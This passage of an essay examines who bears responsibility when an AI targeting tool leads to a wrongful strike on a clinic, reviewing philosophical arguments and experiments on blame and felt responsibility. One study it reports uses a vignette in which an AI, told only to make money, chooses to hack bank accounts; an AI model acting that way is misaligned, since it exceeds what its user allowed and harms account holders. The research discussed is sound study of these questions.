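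To separate the commander's fault from the force's, the investigator can ask what a competent officer in the same post would have done. If that officer would also have approved the clinic as a target, the fault lies in how the force designed the post. If that officer would have caught the error, some of the fault is the commander's. The standard has to be a competent officer rather than a typical one, because a whole headquarters may have stopped reading its target lists.

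Members who did nothing wrong still have work to do, because the force can't search its records or explain them to the families unless particular people do it. For example, an analyst with a perfect excuse may still have a duty to give evidence.

In the Acme story, reprimanding managers counts as part of the firm's guilt. An army eager to show contrition might likewise punish whoever was closest to the killing, even an innocent analyst, and that punishment would then count as part of its guilt. An inquiry therefore has to establish whether any individual was at fault before the army decides how to express its guilt.

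### Punishing something that can't suffer

Armies at least contain people who can understand a complaint, which a targeting tool doesn't. Sparrow also argues that machines can't be morally responsible because nothing can be responsible unless it can be punished. He understands punishment as retribution, which makes wrongdoers suffer because they deserve it, and machines can't suffer. If the force deleted the tool that nominated the clinic, retrained it or cancelled the contract, the supplier might mind very much, but the tool wouldn't suffer.

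The argument that a machine can't be held responsible because it can't suffer also applies to an army, which many people wouldn't want to excuse. Anyone who accepts that disruption can replace pain for an organisation needs another reason for excusing the machine.

*Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* reports List's argument that AI systems might be proper bearers of responsibility, as organisations are. This is the best case for blaming machines, since its defenders require nothing of a machine that they don't also require of a company. Björnsson and Hess also raise the question, noting that machines already take in information, make decisions, act on them and learn. The philosopher D. L. Gogoshin sets a lower bar, and would count a machine as responsible if it could reliably behave according to moral norms.

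Reliable behaviour is too low a standard, because a good lock meets it. List's comparison is stronger, but it doesn't fit the tool that nominated the clinic. That tool makes no judgement about whether bombing a clinic is wrong. It can't find itself at fault, and if its threshold for nominating a site is too low, an engineer has to raise it. A system that followed up its own nominations, recognised that bombing the clinic was wrong and changed its threshold for that reason would be a much better candidate. Even then, the point about hiring would apply, and the people who used the system would have to answer for using it.

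The law has long dealt with people who cause harm through an agent who can't be blamed. *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (Danaher, 2017) gives the example of Grace, who mixes poison with sugar and asks her ten-year-old son to put some in his father's tea. Grace is guilty of using her innocent son to poison his father, but she knew what was in the sugar, and the doctrine requires that kind of intention or knowledge. It would apply to a commander who used the tool as cover for bombing a clinic, but not to one who didn't know the clinic was on the list.

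### What the machine has at stake

In *Find the Gap*, Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant give a reason for excluding machines that doesn't depend on punishment. They call the usual worries about knowledge and control red herrings. Hunger, fatigue and unnoticed cues can shift people's choices, and people often invent their reasons afterwards. Researchers dispute some of these findings, but nobody takes them as a reason to stop demanding answers from one another in daily life. Vallor and Vierkant think these demands are justified because they make people better at responding to moral reasons. On this view, being responsible is a skill that, like mountain biking, takes constant practice and feedback. The feedback works because people have something to lose, such as the trust of others or their place in a community.

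Suppose a doctor misses a diagnosis and the patient is left permanently disabled. The doctor may never find out why, but both know that the doctor has to answer for it, and the patient's distress may lead the doctor to check the next hard case with a colleague. Now suppose the patient instead uploads test results to an autonomous system, which makes the same mistake. A medical professional who works with engineers and data scientists occasionally checks a sample of the system's results, but no one on the team has met the patient, and it is unclear which of them should answer for the mistake. If a single doctor had invented, built and run the system, that doctor would clearly have to answer for it, even without knowing why it went wrong. Vallor and Vierkant infer that the main problem in the second case is that no one is exposed to the patient's response, and that the lack of knowledge or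 control is secondary.

Exposing just anyone won't help. Their example is an airline's desk agent, who faces stranded passengers but didn't strand them and can't get them home. The passengers' anger can hurt the agent but can't improve the airline. The clinic's crew would be in much the same position if the force sent them to face the families.

The argument explains well why blaming a tool achieves nothing, but it is less helpful about who is to blame. A dictator who will never hear from his victims is still responsible for what he did to them, so being out of the victims' reach doesn't make an officer innocent. The medical example also fits war badly. The patient had trusted the doctor, but the people in the clinic had never trusted the armed force with anything. Gunners in earlier wars were just as safe from the anger of the villages they shelled. Vallor and Vierkant accept that corporations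 and bureaucracies opened this gap before AI did, and argue that AI widens it by breaking up decisions that one person used to make.

### Blame that lands in the wrong place

In 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and caused the largest oil spill in history. Many Americans responded by boycotting BP-branded petrol stations. Shoemaker, who was living in New Orleans, recalls that the boycott mostly hurt small business owners, because BP had sold the stations years before.

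John Danaher argued in 2016 that machines could make this kind of misdirected anger more common. People who see a harm want to punish a culprit. If a machine caused the harm and no human deserves blame, that desire has no proper target. Danaher calls this mismatch a retribution gap. He fears that people will settle on a scapegoat, and that trust in the law may suffer if courts keep refusing to punish anyone. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2024) distinguishes honest mistakes from manipulation. People may sincerely blame an operator who took every precaution, or blame the machine and overlook a human who was at fault. A manufacturer or an army could also deliberately encourage the second mistake.

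Kraaijeveld (2020), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, replies that there may be no retribution gap once we understand retributive intuitions properly, and that the more pressing question is what we should do with those intuitions. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the father's wish for punishment shows that somebody deserves it. But scapegoats suffer even when the wish to punish is unjustified, so it matters whom people blame.

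Kneer and Christen tested this with a story based on Sparrow's. They recruited 398 people online in the United States, Japan and Germany and kept 307 after excluding those who failed an attention test, answered too fast or weren't native speakers. In the story, General Smith sends an aircraft to attack an enemy metal factory, but the pilot instead bombs a column of surrendering soldiers and kills them all. The pilot was an experienced human called Woods in half the versions and EMEX2, an AI "fully capable of taking its own decisions", in the rest. Each participant read one version and rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how wrong the bombing was and how causally and morally responsible the pilot and the general were.

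People judged the bombing about equally wrong in both versions. The table shows their ratings of moral responsibility. Differences are in standard deviations, where 0.5 is usually called medium and 0.8 large.

| Moral responsibility | US | Japan | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI pilot | Above the midpoint | Near the midpoint | Above the midpoint |
| How much lower the AI pilot scored than the human pilot | 0.62 | 0.80 | 1.22 |
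| General who sent the AI | Above the midpoint | Above the midpoint | Above the midpoint |
| General who sent the human | Near the midpoint | Above the midpoint | Near the midpoint |
| How much higher the general scored with the AI pilot | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

People were willing to call a robot morally responsible, though Sparrow had expected them to baulk at it. The average rating for the pilot and general together was about the same in both versions, which fits Danaher's prediction that people will look for a culprit even when a machine did the killing.

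The general scored higher when the pilot was an AI than when the pilot was human, but still lower than a human pilot who dropped the bomb. So some of the blame that would have gone to the human pilot moved up to the general, and some went to a machine that cannot respond to it. Kneer and Christen say that people partly exculpate humans higher up the chain who work with an autonomous system, but this needs careful reading because the general's own score rose. They cite experiments by Feier and colleagues that point the same way, in which superiors escaped punishment more easily after delegating a task to a machine than to a person.

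The study used a single story about a deliberate war crime by an independent machine, whereas the clinic's tool only made a suggestion. Two studies from 2026 tested other arrangements, though neither repeated the pilot story. *In the loop, out of sync* describes a hospital AI tool that wrongly gives a patient low priority, and the patient dies. Its first experiment, with 260 people, varied whether a nurse had to authorise the tool's decisions, could step in, or had no part in them. Participants assigned the AI the same share of responsibility in all three arrangements. Their ratings of the nurse were very similar in the first two and changed sharply only in the third, which suggests that people see little difference between approving a decision and being able to stop it.

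The second experiment, with 520 people, varied how well the hospital had set up the system, including whether anyone understood its limits. When the setup was bad, people blamed the IT staff and the hospital's board more, but they blamed the nurse no less. The same is probably true for the clinic's analyst. If the public learned about the 60-second limit, it might blame the officer more without blaming the analyst any less.

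In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) used a story in which an AI hacks bank accounts. When the user had told the AI to make money by hacking, participants rated the user's blame at 87 out of 100 and the AI's at 47. When the user had only told it to make money and the AI chose to hack, they rated the AI's blame at 74 and the user's at 50. Adding the developer to the story led participants to assign a smaller causal role to the user, but not to the AI. An army tells its tool to find weapons stores and lets it choose the buildings, which is closer to the second case. If people judge the clinic case the same way, they will tend to blame the tool more than the commander, and a prominent supplier may draw still more attention away from the commander.

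An inquiry can guard against this by writing a second version of its account of the strike, with a human clerk in place of the software. The clerk nominates 200 sites and gets ten wrong. The panel then notes what it would blame the clerk for, such as nominating a building on one poor image. In the real case, the panel must assign each of those faults to whoever set the threshold, tested the tool or chose to rely on it, or say that nobody was at fault, rather than leave any of them with the software. The same exercise may protect the commander, since the general in the pilot story drew more blame when there was no human pilot to share it. If the commander looks worse in the software version, the panel should be able to name something the commander did or knew that explains the difference.

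## Measuring whether AI advice makes people feel less responsible

Kneer and Christen measured how onlookers divide blame between people and machines. The people who make the decision may judge their own responsibility differently. If the analyst and commander in the clinic case felt less responsible because software had proposed the site, their lack of guilt may have started before anyone fired. Psychologists have begun to test whether AI advice makes people feel less responsible, and some of their studies have tested soldiers.

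### The moral buffer

The hypothesis predates today's AI. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006), Cummings warned that computer interfaces for weapons could become a moral buffer, her term for the psychological distance an interface puts between a person and the harm done through it. She distinguishes this from what the psychologist Albert Bandura calls moral disengagement, in which people switch off their conscience to do something reprehensible. A moral buffer requires no such motive, and a badly designed screen can create it even for a conscientious officer. Cummings thinks disengagement may follow, however.

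A buffer might form because the victim is out of sight. Cummings cites Stanley Milgram's experiments from the early 1960s, in which volunteers believed they were giving someone electric shocks. By her account, 70 percent refused when they could see the person, but only 35 percent when they couldn't. A buffer might also form because members of a group tend to feel less responsible for a task than someone doing it alone. Cummings suspects that a computer can act as one more member of the group, but says this needs research.

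The clinic's commander worked at a screen and relied on an AI tool, but a commander who approves sites that officers found by hand uses a screen without AI. The drone experiments described below varied whether people had AI advice but kept them at a screen throughout. They therefore test whether people hand some responsibility to the software, but can't show the effect of distance.

### Ratings and time estimates

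Psychologists can ask people to rate how responsible they feel, but these ratings can be biased because people like to take credit for success and to look good in front of an experimenter. Psychologists therefore also use an indirect measure of the sense of agency, the experience of causing an outcome by one's own action.

In one test, a participant presses a key, hears a tone a fraction of a second later, and estimates the delay. People judge the delay to be shorter when they pressed the key voluntarily than when a magnetic pulse to the brain made their finger move, an effect psychologists call intentional binding. Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, add that the effect is stronger when the person had a meaningful choice. The measure is hard to fake because few participants would know which estimate makes them look responsible.

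Neither measure captures all of the felt burden, because neither assesses whether the person sees a killing as morally serious. Someone who swats a fly may feel entirely responsible for its death without thinking it matters. A commander could likewise rate their responsibility as high for every strike without seeing any of them as grave.

### What orders and automation do to the sense of agency

Experiments on obedience suggest how much these measures can change. *Only giving orders?* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018) tested 36 women in groups of three, who took turns as commander, agent and victim. The agent could press a key that gave the victim a real, painful shock and earned the agent five euro cents. Sometimes the agent chose freely while the commander watched. At other times the commander decided and gave the order, and also earned five cents per shock. The women rated their responsibility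 as agents at 89 percent when they had chosen freely and 41 percent when they had obeyed. Their time estimates also differed, suggesting a weaker sense of agency under orders. They judged a delay that averaged half a second to be 437 milliseconds after a free choice and 487 after an order.

The commanders rated themselves 81.5 percent responsible for what they ordered, but they judged the delay to be as long as when they had merely watched. Their time estimates may partly reflect the method, since a commander who gives a spoken order presses no key. *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022) compared people who decided whether a third party should give a shock with people who only passed on the experimenter's decision. Their time estimates didn't differ, whether a human or a robot carried out the order. In a separate experiment, brain scans of 23 people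 showed that activity in regions linked to empathy for pain was equally low in both roles, and lower than in people who had given shocks themselves in an earlier study. The scans come closer to measuring whether the harm felt serious, although brain activity is an uncertain guide to what someone feels.

Military life might affect people's sense of agency even before AI advice is involved. In the study of military training, civilian students gave shorter estimates when they chose freely than when they obeyed. Junior cadets didn't, because their sense of agency was weaker than the students' even when nobody gave them orders. Privates resembled the junior cadets, while senior cadets in officer training resembled the civilians. Caspar and colleagues compared different people at one time, so they can't show that training caused the differences. They did check whether cadets with a weak sense of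 agency drop out before the senior years, but found that those who left had a stronger sense of agency than those who stayed. A force that wants to know how its junior analysts respond to AI shouldn't assume they resemble its officers.

Automation seems to have a similar effect. In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) tested 13 people on a flight simulator. Avoiding another aircraft on their path took three steps: choosing a new heading, dialling it in and pressing a button to engage it. At the four levels of automation, the computer did none of these steps, only the choice, the choice and the dialling, or all three. With each increase in automation, people's time estimates grew longer and their ratings of how much they had caused the manoeuvre fell.

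When the computer chose and dialled the heading, the person only had to press the button, which makes this condition a fair model of approving a target list. When people chose the heading themselves, they pressed the same button but experienced the result as closer in time to the press. The sense of agency apparently depends on what someone did before the final press. Neither the clinic's analyst, who never searched for targets, nor the commander, who received finished lists, had taken part in those earlier steps.

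But the lower ratings were also accurate, because a person who only presses the button has done less to cause the manoeuvre. When people report less responsibility with automation, they may be describing their job correctly. In that case, the remedy is to change the job rather than how people feel about it.

### Cadets at a simulated drone desk

A team at Belgium's Royal Military Academy, working with researchers in Lille and Ghent, applied these methods to a task closer to targeting. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), cadets played drone operators who had to decide whether to attack, given the enemies present and the risk of collateral damage. They made both easy and morally hard decisions without AI, with an aggressive AI and with a conservative one. The cadets said they felt less responsible when working with either AI. On the indirect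 measure, their sense of agency rose in the morally hard situations.

These results can both be true of the same person because they come from different comparisons. The cadets reported less responsibility when they worked with AI than without it, and their sense of agency was stronger in hard decisions than in easy ones. A cadet may feel more involved when civilians are at risk and still think that the AI shares the responsibility. The rise in agency counts against a simple version of the moral buffer, in which a screen and a machine adviser numb people to everything, because the cadets still responded to the moral difficulty of the case.

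The same four researchers then tested time pressure in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025). They had 36 cadets and officers decide whether to attack groups of enemies. In the morally hard cases, an attack threatened civilians or infrastructure, but holding back could endanger allied troops. Participants had 15 seconds for some decisions and four for others. When there was an AI, it gave advice after they had reviewed the scenario. They then saw a picture of the outcome, good or bad, and rated how responsible they felt for the decision from -100 ("not at all") to 100 ("fully").

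The average responsibility rating was 75.22 without AI and 69.11 with it. It was 73.26 when participants had 15 seconds and 70.82 when they had four. Time pressure mattered a little more in the morally hard cases, where the rating fell from 73.82 to 70.28. Salatino and colleagues suggest that time pressure may make people rely more on the AI. If so, we would expect the AI to have a larger effect on responsibility under time pressure, but they report no sign of this.

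A follow-up, *Split-Second Decisions*, did find that people felt less responsible with AI advice, especially under high time pressure. This time, some of the AI's suggestions were obviously wrong. To find hard enough cases, the researchers had five officers assess 128 situations, then asked five others what they would do in the 55 most demanding. According to the paper's supplement, they kept 15 in which at least one officer would have attacked, and in those, the officers chose to attack only 20 percent of the time.

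When the AI's recommendation was wrong, participants appeared to readjust their sense of responsibility. They probably felt more responsible again, perhaps because noticing a mistake reminds people that they have to decide for themselves. This is encouraging, but it depends on people noticing the mistake. The clinic looked like a plausible weapons store on the analyst's screen, so nothing would have prompted the analyst to question the tool's recommendation. A run of good recommendations before the first bad one might make an analyst even less likely to question it.

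### When only one option is left

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) varied how much of the decision a support system left to a person. In their online study, 274 people supervised an autonomous delivery drone through ten emergencies, such as bad weather or a broken camera. Each time, the screen listed six possible actions. Depending on the group, the system left all six available or greyed out all but four, two or one. Participants had seven seconds to pick an available action or reject them all.

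People with one available action felt less responsible than everyone else, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. People with one action also had a weaker sense that they had caused the outcome or understood the situation. They could reject that action, but did so in only about 3 percent of decisions. Faas and colleagues call this a pseudo-choice because doing nothing couldn't save the drone. Participants also rated how responsible the system and its developer were. The developer's rating didn't change, but the paper is inconsistent about the system's. Its abstract reports no change, while its results show a difference between people with one action and people with six.

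The last emergency ended in a crash whatever anyone did, so that everybody would experience a failure before giving a rating. People with several options were no more able to prevent the crash than people with one, but they felt more responsible because they seemed to have a choice. Felt responsibility can therefore be a misleading measure of control. A military force could raise its commanders' ratings of their own responsibility by adding a second option to each entry on a target list, even if both options led to the same strike.

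If the clinic's commander could remove a site without trouble, this experiment gives little reason to think the commander felt much less responsible. But if the last officer who refused a list lost their post, the commander may have experienced the choice much as the participants with one button did. In that case, whoever punished the refusal would deserve more of the blame for the missing guilt than the software.

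### Sharing a decision with a machine or a colleague

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, a preprint by Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (April 2026), seems to point in the opposite direction. Participants imagined working at a bank, where they processed loans with either an AI or a human colleague and an audit then found that their team had discriminated against applicants. They assigned themselves 48 points of responsibility out of 100 when their partner was an AI and 41 when it was a human. In a second version, about loans that customers couldn't repay, the scores were 59 and 48. The difference appeared again in a larger study, and when participants judged someone else.

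Nyilasy and colleagues think people see the AI as less autonomous because it works within limits that others set. This makes it look more like a tool carrying out instructions than a partner who can take half the blame. When participants judged other people, those who saw the human as the more autonomous partner also assigned the human more responsibility, which supports this explanation. People likewise blamed the general in Kneer and Christen's story more when the pilot was an AI.

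This doesn't contradict the Belgian results, because the comparison is different. The cadets decided either alone or with an AI, whereas nobody at the imaginary bank worked alone. People may feel most responsible when they decide alone, somewhat less with an AI, and least with a human colleague. The slider also made participants divide a fixed amount of responsibility between two partners, although in real life both can be fully responsible. And the participants only read about a mistake, rather than making a decision themselves.

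The comparison with human advice still matters for targeting because few commanders have worked alone. Before the software, an intelligence officer would have given the commander target files. If Nyilasy and colleagues' result carries over, replacing that officer with software could make the commander feel more responsible, though adding software to a decision the commander used to make alone would make them feel less responsible. Anyone who says that AI makes commanders feel less responsible should therefore specify what arrangement they are comparing it with.

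### The size of the effect

The Belgian scale spans 200 points, so a six-point fall is only 3% of its range. Converting the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100 allows a rough comparison with the other studies. The comparison can't be exact because the tasks and participants differed.

| Comparison | First rating | Second rating | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing freely, then obeying an order (Caspar and colleagues, 2018) | 89 | 41 | −48 |
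| Deciding without AI, then with AI (Salatino and colleagues) | 88 | 85 | −3 |
| Having 15 seconds, then four (Salatino and colleagues) | 87 | 85 | −1 (before rounding) |
| Human partner, then AI partner, in the discrimination story (Nyilasy and colleagues) | 41 | 48 | +7 |

On this scale, taking orders reduced people's sense of responsibility about 16 times as much as taking AI advice did. The AI's effect was still fairly consistent from person to person. The average change divided by its standard deviation was about 0.57 for AI advice and 1.37 for orders. If the changes followed a bell curve, roughly seven in ten of the Belgian participants would have felt less responsible with the AI, most of them only slightly.

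Even with AI advice, the average participant felt very responsible. An effect this small can't explain why nobody in the clinic's chain feels any guilt. Pressure to approve would be a better explanation, since orders and the loss of real options have produced the clearest falls in felt responsibility. Small effects could add up if they occur in several people along the chain, but no experiment described here has measured a whole chain, and multiplying the Belgian figure by the number of people involved would be a mistake.

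### What a rating can show

Someone may give a lower rating because they feel less responsible, believe the software contributed more, or want an excuse ready. The Belgian ratings are harder to interpret because people gave them after both good and bad outcomes. Someone who feels "fully responsible" for saving allied troops is taking credit, which has little to do with the burden of having killed civilians. Averaging the ratings over both kinds of outcome could hide a large fall after bad ones, or show a fall when people only claim less credit for good ones.

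The participants also made decisions both with and without AI and rated their responsibility repeatedly, so many could probably guess what the researchers were comparing. Some may have given lower ratings with the AI because that seemed the sensible answer. The indirect measure protects against this, but its result in the first Belgian study was about hard versus easy decisions, so it doesn't settle whether AI advice weakens the sense of agency.

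### From the simulator to a headquarters

A simulation might underestimate the effect. The Belgian participants studied each scenario before the AI gave its advice, but in the clinic case the tool had chosen the site before anyone looked at it. Berberian and colleagues' results suggest that losing those earlier steps matters. The participants also worked with the AI only briefly, whereas an analyst who has checked thousands of nominations may have come to treat the tool's output as the normal starting point.

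An experiment that gives everyone the same AI advice also can't show when people would choose to consult an AI. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, people decided how to divide real money with someone else and could involve an AI in the decision. Those who attributed more responsibility to the AI were more likely to involve it. Officers who can choose when to consult a tool might do so most often for the decisions they least want to be responsible for.

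There are equally good reasons to think that a simulation exaggerates the effect. Nobody dies in it, so participants have little to feel responsible for, and a mention of AI may be enough to change their ratings. Real drone crews have more to feel responsible for, and working through a screen evidently doesn't remove that burden for everyone. *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, a review of research on drone personnel, describes guilt over killing and anxiety about collateral damage among operators who select targets and carry out strikes. Preliminary evidence suggests that these operators have more moral distress and burnout than those who only watch.

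Real officers may also have to explain their decisions afterwards. Cummings reports an experiment in which people in a flight simulator showed less automation bias when they had to justify their decisions. The prospect of an inquiry might also keep officers feeling responsible, though it might equally make them more eager to blame the machine. And advice can hardly determine a decision if people ignore it, as Dobos and colleagues' 81 Australian cadets seem to have done with AI labels on footage they could see for themselves.

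It is hard to say which of these errors is larger. The safest conclusion is that AI advice can slightly reduce how responsible military personnel say they feel in a simulation. The three-point reduction is not a reliable estimate of the effect in a working headquarters.

### What a force could measure in its own units

A force doesn't have to wait for better experiments elsewhere. It could add a few questions to its own exercises, which can be much more realistic than a laboratory task. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, for example, had 62 American cadets work with a robot or human adviser for three months before testing how its advice affected a moral choice. The force that bombed the clinic could do the following:

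1. Ask separate questions. "Was this your decision?", "Could you have stopped it?" and "How serious did it seem?" will tell the force more than a single rating of responsibility.
2. Vary where the targets come from. In an exercise, the same people could review sites that a tool nominated, sites that an intelligence officer nominated and sites they found themselves. The force should also vary the time for each check, including the 60 seconds it really allows.
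3. Have each person divide responsibility among all the posts in the chain. Suppose the analyst gives the commander 80 points out of 100, and the commander gives the analyst 80. The force has then found a dangerous misunderstanding before anyone has died of it.
4. Ask again after people learn what was in the building, and keep the answers about wrong strikes apart from the rest.
5. Compare the answers with people's real powers. A commander who feels in charge of a list but can't remove anything from it has been misled, and a high rating there is a bad sign.

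If the effect is as consistent across people as in the Belgian study, the force would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting it by testing fewer than 30 people, each working both with and without the tool. Detecting an effect half that size would take about 100 people. The answers should stay anonymous and out of disciplinary files, because people who fear punishment will answer to protect themselves. A unit's ratings also shouldn't count towards anyone's promotion, because officers would soon report feeling fully responsible whether or not they did.

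Time estimates would be much less useful outside the laboratory. Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues note that the method stops working when the effect comes more than about four seconds after the action, and a missile usually takes longer than that to hit. A simulator could play a tone just after the commander presses "approve", but the estimate would then show how closely the commander connects the button with the tone rather than with the strike on the clinic.

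## Judging whether the felt burden restrains killing

A slight fall in how responsible people feel might make no difference to who dies. It matters if people who feel less responsible approve strikes that they would otherwise have stopped. The brake claim holds that they do, and it has three steps:

1. When a force divides a killing among several people and a piece of software, each person feels less of the burden.
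2. People who feel less of the burden check targets less carefully, or are less reluctant to approve them.
3. They therefore approve more wrongful strikes.

Ratings of felt responsibility are evidence only about step 1. Step 3 follows from step 2 if a more careful or more reluctant person could have caught the mistakes. Most of the dispute is therefore about step 2.

Either care or reluctance could have saved the clinic, but they have different effects. Suppose two analysts each reject eight of the day's ten wrong sites. One checks more carefully and still approves all 190 genuine weapons stores. The other hesitates over everything and also rejects 60 genuine stores, some of whose weapons the enemy later uses. Anyone who wants the felt burden to restrain killing should hope that it makes analysts more careful rather than more reluctant.

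Dividing the work can also cause wrongful strikes without changing what anyone feels. The analyst may approve a doubtful site because the commander will also review it, and the commander may never see the image that raised the doubt. Both may trust the tool too much. So if strikes involving more people and more software killed more civilians, the lack of a felt burden might not be the cause.

### The case against cold killing

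Renic and Schwarz (2023) argue in *Crimes of Dispassion*, a paper on autonomous weapons, that killing without feeling loosens restraint. They say that some of the worst killing in history was calm and methodical, in reply to people who expect such weapons to behave better than soldiers because machines feel no fear or hatred.

They take their explanation from the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who argued in 1973 that three processes weaken people's ordinary inhibitions against violence: authorization, routinization and dehumanization. Once an authority has authorized the killing, the people who carry it out stop treating it as theirs to judge. Routinization breaks the killing into small, repeated tasks, so people rarely have to make decisions and can focus on the details instead of the meaning. Dehumanization deprives the victims of their standing as people, and Kelman thought it also damaged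 the killers, who stop acting on their own values.

All three fit the clinic's chain to some extent, even though people approved every strike. Renic and Schwarz think a machine can acquire authority just by seeming neutral and clever, whatever the rank of the person using it. An analyst who spends a minute on each of 200 files has a routine. A commander who reads a list of 20 sites learns very little about who is inside them.

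Their closest historical parallel is the American war in Vietnam. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, tried to manage the war with statistics, and the military came to measure progress by counting enemy dead. American troops often treated anyone in ordinary Vietnamese clothes as a possible enemy. Wayne Smith, an American medic, later called the body count "a real incentivizing of death". But his remark supports a different explanation at least as well, which is that soldiers who get credit for bodies have a reason to kill more people, however they feel about it. If the force that hit the clinic had a quota of 200 targets a day, dropping the quota might save more people than making anyone feel the weight of killing again.

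The older cases Renic and Schwarz discuss, including Nazi Germany and the British campaign against the Boers, have a more serious form of this weakness. Civilians suffered because leaders chose policies that targeted them, so it is hard to tell how much the coldness of the system added. Renic and Schwarz say that they don't equate autonomous weapons with genocide, and that much systematic organisation in war is harmless.

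Renic and Schwarz argue that the United States first justified drone strikes as a response to confirmed senior terrorists, then let the standard slip as the killing became routine. Barack Obama later said that the programme had begun to create "the illusion that it is not war". Yet they add in a note that the dehumanization operated mainly at the level of policy, and that many accounts describe the strain on those who carried out the strikes. If so, the crews felt the burden and the standard slipped anyway, because the crews didn't set it. The burden can restrain only people who have some power over what happens. In the clinic's chain, those people include the officer who set the pace, who may never have looked at a target.

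The burden also has to be felt before a killing to restrain it. Renic and Schwarz open with Claude Eatherly, a former American pilot who felt immense guilt over his fairly minor part in the bombing of Hiroshima. His case shows that someone with a small role can still feel a heavy burden. But guilt felt after a killing can at most restrain later ones.

Dawes states the causal claim most directly in *Autonomous weapons as a solution to war crimes?* (2022). He argues that when we face someone, we can't help noticing whether they are young or frightened, and this inhibits us, whereas at a distance we don't notice such things. He adds that people feel much less responsible for allowing violence than for committing it, and that users of autonomous weapons only allow it. This last point is weaker for decision support, where people still commit the violence. In the clinic strike, the commander approved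 the site and the crew fired. But Dawes also observes that most harm to civilians comes from mistakes and accepted "collateral damage", not from atrocities. The clinic strike was a mistake, so the history of atrocities may be a poor guide to what would have prevented it.

In *AI, war and (in)humanity*, Wilson (2025) argues that empathy and caution act as a check on violence by helping people notice what a rule has left out. She accepts that emotions can also lead to revenge killings. Her argument is plausible, but it is about how moral judgement works and isn't based on data about strikes.

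### Fear, anger and the survey in Iraq

The roboticist Arkin draws the opposite lesson from soldiers' emotions in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*. Arkin thinks machines could come to obey the laws of war better than people do. A robot needn't protect itself, so it can wait until its target is clearly identified. It also needn't be subject to "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already expect. Arkin cites this as a likely factor in the 1988 downing of an Iranian airliner by the American warship Vincennes.

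The Vincennes case also counts against a simple version of the claim that the felt burden restrains killing. People who believe an aircraft is about to attack them have strong reason to take the decision seriously, and they can still make a terrible mistake.

Arkin's main evidence about soldiers is a 2006 survey by a US Army mental health team in Iraq. *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (Harben, 2007) reports that the team questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines. About 10 percent said they had mistreated non-combatants, which meant damaging property or hitting or kicking someone when it wasn't necessary. Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to report this as those with low levels. But the same was true of soldiers who had seen a lot of combat and of those who screened positive for a mental health problem, and the three often occur together. A soldier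 who has lost friends in an ambush may well be angry, and probably also spends more time searching hostile houses, where there are more chances to hurt someone.

Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, point out that the 2006 report included no systematic analysis of what predicted mistreatment. They attempted one with 421 soldiers from a single brigade. Soldiers who screened positive for PTSD had about four times the odds of having mistreated non-combatants. This association disappeared once the researchers adjusted for combat exposure and other differences, leaving combat exposure as the only significant predictor. They didn't test anger, so its association with mistreatment might or might not have disappeared too. Only 28 of the soldiers reported mistreatment, so the analysis is fragile.

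The same researchers assessed a remedy in which unit leaders used film clips to discuss looting, killing non-combatants and reporting comrades, in sessions of 60 to 90 minutes. The share of soldiers who reported damaging property needlessly fell from 13.6 percent before the training to 5 percent three months after it. The share who would report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36 to 59 percent. The researchers couldn't assign the training at random, so something else may have contributed, but the soldiers surveyed afterward had seen somewhat more combat than those surveyed before and still behaved better. The discussions may have made soldiers feel the seriousness of what they were doing, or the soldiers may simply have learned what their leaders expected.

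Even if anger does cause mistreatment, we learn little from that about the felt burden, because how angry someone is with the enemy is a separate matter from how seriously they take killing. Arkin reports that in the 2006 survey 17 percent agreed that troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents. That view shows the lack of regard that Strawson thought resentment responds to. A soldier can hold it in any mood, so taking away the soldier's anger wouldn't necessarily change it.

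Some of Arkin's evidence also supports his opponents. His list of possible causes of war crimes includes dehumanizing names for the enemy and pressure to produce a high body count. He accepts that technology makes "numbed killing" possible, in which someone who kills from far away pretends the dead weren't human and feels no regret. He concludes that engineers should build restraint into the weapons, while Renic and Schwarz want to preserve it in people.

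He also repeats S. L. A. Marshall's famous claim about soldiers' reluctance to kill. Marshall wrote in 1947 that of 400 American soldiers in the Second World War, only 15 percent had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80 percent had had the chance. Historians have since questioned whether Marshall had systematic data. Even if Marshall was right, the men who didn't fire weren't showing restraint in the relevant sense, because armed enemies were lawful targets.

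### Heller's attack on the idealised human

In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2023) objects that almost every critique of these weapons depends on their not being human. Some critics say that only a combatant who can suffer should decide to kill, and others that machines can't feel the compassion the law requires. Heller thinks human decision-making in combat is too irrational to be trusted in this way. He lists biases including overconfidence and anchoring, the tendency to stick too closely to the first suggestion. He therefore expects fighting without human control to cause fewer needless deaths.

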